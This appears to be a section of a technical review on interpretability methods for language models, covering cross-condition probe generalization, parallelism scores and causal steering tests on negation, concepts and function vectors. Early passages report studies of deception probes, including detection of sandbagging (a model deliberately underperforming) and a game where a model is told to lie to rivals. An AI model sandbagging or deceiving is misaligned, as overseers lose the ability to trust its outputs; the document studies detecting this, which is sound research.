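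Choosing the components can matter even more. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. Selecting components by interpreting what they encode raised AUROC from a baseline of 0.606 to 0.662. A greedy search, which the paper treats as an upper bound, reached 0.832. If such a search uses the target data's labels, its result shows that a transferable subspace exists, but not that a probe would find it from the training conditions.

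Re-centring the test activations or choosing a new threshold for them also uses the test data. As *Latent Undertow* points out, tuning a threshold on each new dataset tests the probe and the calibration together. Such a correction can still be justified. For example, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that moving from plain text to a chat format shifted truth probes' scores but left the direction intact. The analysis is also worth repeating without any coordinates that have very large variance.

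Finally, a difference between conditions may come from refitting the probe. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the ally prompts for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival prompts, while a single probe fitted under another wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. So the low score doesn't show that the model lacked a direction that transfers. A fixed probe can also do worse. One fell to 0.282 on the version of the game with an inferred bit, where refitted probes reached 1.000.

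### What to report with a score

A published CCGP or PS is much easier to interpret if it comes with the following:

- the chance level and the score of a text-only classifier on the same splits
- the number of prompts for each combination of label, condition and likely confounder, including any empty combinations
- the correlation between the label and text probability within each condition
- results for every layer, and the data used to choose any layer that the paper singles out
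- every step that used activations or labels from the test conditions, including centring, thresholds and dimension reduction
- the accuracy of a probe trained on the test condition itself, which shows whether there was a signal to find
- the token position relative to the chat template, because, as Jayabahu notes, "three tokens before the end" is a different kind of token in different models

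## Whether the model uses the shared direction

A high CCGP shows that a single linear readout could decode the variable in several conditions, but not that the model contains such a readout. The researcher trains the probe outside the network, so its score would be the same even if no later layer responded to the probe's direction.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three properties. A variable is *weakly decodable* if a probe can predict it on new inputs similar to the training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still works after researchers change the inputs to give the variable a different value. It is *steerable* if shifting the activations along the probe's direction makes the model behave as though the variable had changed. CCGP is closest to a test of strong decodability, while testing steerability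 requires an intervention.

### A causal counterpart to CCGP

To test steerability across conditions, researchers extract a direction in one condition and apply it in another:

1. Compute the coding direction in condition A, for example the mean activation of negated English sentences minus that of affirmative ones.
2. Choose a layer and a strength, using prompts that play no part in the final test.
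3. Run the model on prompts from condition B, such as French sentences, and add the direction to the activations at that layer. If the prompts already have the property, subtract it instead.
4. Measure how often the output changes in the intended way.
5. Repeat with condition B's own direction to find out how large an effect to expect.

Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this kind when they used a direction from city statements to change verdicts on Spanish words.

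In the constructed example, the coding direction for truth is (4, 0, 2) among affirmative statements and (4, 0, −2) among negated ones. How well the affirmative direction works on negated statements depends on what the later layers read.

| What the later layers read | Effect of the affirmative direction on negated statements, relative to the negated direction |
|---|---|
| Only **u** | 100% |
| The negated coding direction | 60% |
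| Only **w** | −100% |
| Neither **u** nor **w** | Neither direction has any effect |

The activations are the same in every row, so CCGP and PS are too.

The output could also change simply because the model was disturbed, so the test needs controls. Random vectors of the same length show whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. A direction for a different concept is a stricter control. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) requires a direction for "Paris" to make words about Paris more probable relative to words about Tokyo. The Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither. The paper also sets the vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, because a vector that barely affects one model may severely disrupt another.

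Steering tests also need to measure side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods of controlling Gemma 2 2B. One of them, A-PSR, strengthened the target concept about equally in the original language and in others (1.31 and 1.34 on the study's scale), but it damaged instruction-following more in the other languages (0.58, compared with 0.48 in the original).

### Negation in four languages

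In October 2026, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues published *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, a causal transfer test of negation. They gave translation tasks to six open models: Gemma 3 (1B, 4B and 12B), Qwen3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, they computed a negation direction from 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in polarity, using the activation at the first token of the verb. They then added or subtracted the direction at every token of a new source sentence and checked whether the translation changed polarity but otherwise kept its content.

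For each model, the researchers searched the layers between 10% and 55% of its depth and chose one based on its results on English. The chosen layers ranged from layer 8 in the smallest Gemma model to layer 17 in the largest. In Llama, it was layer 10 of 32.

The English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and the language. These ranges appear to include English itself. In the two larger Gemma models and Qwen3.5 9B, the English direction added negation in at least 93% of cases and removed it in at least 88% in each of the other three languages.

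Transfer between languages was nearly as effective as steering within a language. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the six models.

| | Negation added | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the same language | 80% to 97% | 88% to 97% |
| Direction from another language | 80% to 95% | 80% to 95% |

The two rates also rose and fell together from layer to layer. Random directions of the same length had a median success rate of 0% for addition and at most 8% for removal. A random disturbance can apparently make a model drop a "not" but hardly ever insert one, so the addition results are stronger evidence.

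Transfer was not always symmetric. In Llama, the French direction removed negation from 95% of French sentences but only 43% of English ones, while the English direction removed it from at least 77% of sentences in every language. PS is symmetric, so it couldn't predict the asymmetry. The strength of the intervention may be partly responsible. Each direction kept the strength that worked best in its own language, so a good direction could fail in another language because that strength was too weak or too strong there, just as a probe with the right direction can fail because its threshold is wrong.

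The researchers also made the interventions stronger than natural differences, multiplying each direction by 2, 4 or 6, where 1 would equal the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences. At layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, a multiplier of 2 added negation to only 9% of English sentences, while a multiplier of 4 added it to 97%. Later layers clearly respond to an exaggerated version of the direction, but the model may also use other information when it reads an ordinary "not".

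The languages may share a marker for the word "not" rather than a representation of a negated sentence's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded mainly to the words for "not" in all four languages, and steering with that feature alone succeeded in at least 91% of cases. The models sometimes translated a negated Chinese phrase with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 such cases. But the Chinese source still contained a word for "not", so this result doesn't rule out that the languages share only a marker for the word.

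The study also shows how one coordinate can distort PS. The cosines between languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, but only after the researchers set one very large coordinate in each Gemma model to zero. With that coordinate included, the average cosine in the 4B model was 0.96 instead of 0.64. Removing it from the steering vectors changed success rates by 4 percentage points at most, so it seems to contribute little to negation. This evidence is slightly weaker for the two larger Gemma models, because the researchers scaled what remained of each vector back up to the vector's original length. That made the remaining part about three times stronger, which could have hidden a drop in success rates.

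### Steering and decoding in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen's audit, published in August 2026, tested whether reported similarities between language models and brains still appear under stricter measurement. It covered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

The main experiment used directions for concepts such as Paris, computed by subtracting the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. Steering with the raw vectors at a fixed layer and strength seemed to grow steadily more effective from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, as measured by the probability of the target's first token. But the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same strength setting produced a different relative change in each model's activations.

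They then measured steering strength relative to the activation and compared the probability of target words with that of control words. They chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others. Steering still had a significant effect in all 17 models, but the five Qwen3 models up to 14B no longer showed a significant trend with model size. The slope was +0.31 per doubling, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.11 to +0.73.

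Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting the units, the readout or the operating point (the layer and strength) alone is enough to remove the apparent growth. Their breakdown shows this directly only for the readout, because all four combinations they tested (raw or relative units, with a fixed or selected operating point) used the corrected readout. None showed a significant trend, although the interval for raw units at a fixed point, −0.02 to +0.62, barely included zero.

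The main interval also understates the uncertainty in the trend, because Wu and colleagues resampled concepts rather than models. If we treat the five models as the observations, their published effects, which range from 6.9 to 17.2, give an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3 per doubling of model size. The audit shows that the original evidence for growth was unreliable, but it can't show that steerability is independent of size.

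Only one of the four phenomena in the audit was consistent in every model. Linear probes could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activation at its name, explaining 43% to 68% of the variance for cities left out of training. Shuffling the labels brought this close to zero. By contrast, neurons for numbers peaked at a preferred value or responded steadily more to larger numbers, depending on how the researchers selected them. Either Chinese or English could seem easier to localize, depending on whether the researchers ranked neurons by activity or by effect on the model's predictions.

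The map is the most consistent of the four results, but as Wu and colleagues note, it is also the only one that involves no intervention, no selection of neurons and no choice of steering strength. It therefore doesn't show whether the models use the map. It isn't a strong test of abstraction either, because the held-out cities came from a random split of 45. Training on some continents and testing on others would be closer to CCGP.

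Comparisons of CCGP and PS across model sizes have similar problems. A layer at the same relative depth can come before a transition in one model and after it in another, and PS can have more sampling error in larger models. A fair comparison needs a layer and a null chosen separately for each model, and a confidence interval that treats each model as one observation.

### When a decodable variable has no effect

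In the negation study, probes for polarity were accurate across a wider range of layers than steering was effective in. One likely reason is that steering changed activations only at the source sentence's tokens. By the later layers, the model may already have copied the polarity to the positions where it writes the translation. A probe could then still read polarity from the source tokens, even though changing it there would no longer affect the translation.

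A null result can also come from a weak test. In the game where a model lied to rivals, Jayabahu found that adding the direction of the perfect truth probe did not consistently change how often the model told the truth. The added vectors were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, whereas the weakest setting in Wu and colleagues' search was 25%. The model also already gave no truthful answers, so the test could detect only an increase.

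*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a decodable signal lowered performance on medical tasks by 3.6 percentage points, and that the damage was specific to that direction. Steering along the same direction with a fixed vector did not correct the models' failures. These results are compatible because erasure tests whether the computation depends on the information, while a fixed vector pushes every prompt the same way even if each failure needs a different correction.

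### When steering works without a decodable answer

Work on *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt, shows the opposite disagreement. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computed these vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. Each vector was the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without any.

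To test decodability, Nadaf used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which tokens are already most likely there. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens did not reveal the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in three. On the capitals task, steering the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave 88% accuracy, but the correct answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in 5.6% of cases.

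This is weaker evidence against linear codes than it seems, because the two tests concern different variables. The vector probably encodes the task, "name the capital", while the logit lens tests for the answer, "Paris", in a run without steering. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf attributes these five cases to nonlinear encoding, but compared the network only with the logit lens and a slightly adjusted version of it, so an ordinary linear probe might also have recovered the answer.

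Successful steering doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses the direction either. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an intervention can act through a "dormant pathway", which has little effect until the researcher activates it.

### Do more parallel directions transfer better?

Nadaf also applied function vectors from one prompt template to another, in 4,032 pairings. After controlling for the task, the cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer. In the base Llama model, 4,616 cases had a cosine above 0.80 but an accuracy below 40%. The way Nadaf built the vectors may explain some of this, because every vector includes the difference between prompts with and without examples. That shared difference could make vectors parallel without helping the model do the task.

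Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering across 36 datasets about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples had similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. This measures agreement between examples in one dataset, whereas the parallelism score compares averages from different conditions.

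Steering was also more reliable when positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours, but it measured separation by the size of the activation difference. Braun's measure accounts for the spread of the examples, which could explain the disagreement. Even when steering worked on average, 29% to 43% of individual samples moved in the wrong direction in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

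No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report CCGP or PS by name together with causal transfer of the same directions. Zeng and Wang's parallelism loss changes the geometry through training and doesn't move a direction from one condition to another. The negation study comes close. It reports probe transfer, cosines and steering for the same four languages, but it doesn't test whether steering transfers best for the language pairs with higher cosines or better probe transfer.

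The other close match is *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), which studied seven relations, such as antonyms, in English questions, questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. In four models, it selected one set of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) by their causal effect on the answer, and another by how similar their outputs were for the same relation across formats. At most four heads were in the top 20 of both sets.

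The researchers made steering vectors from each set of heads and tested them on prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into French. After "salty", the causal heads' vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but their vector from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The format-independent heads' vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But these heads had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so the most abstract code doesn't seem to start the task.

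Opiełka and colleagues also report that the causal heads' vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal across formats, but PS need not be near zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations in the same format had an average cosine of about 0.90, so most of each vector reflects the format. PS would compare differences, such as antonym minus synonym, which cancel the format's contribution. Those differences could be parallel across formats even though the full vectors are not. Steering with them would show whether the causal heads share a direction for the relation.
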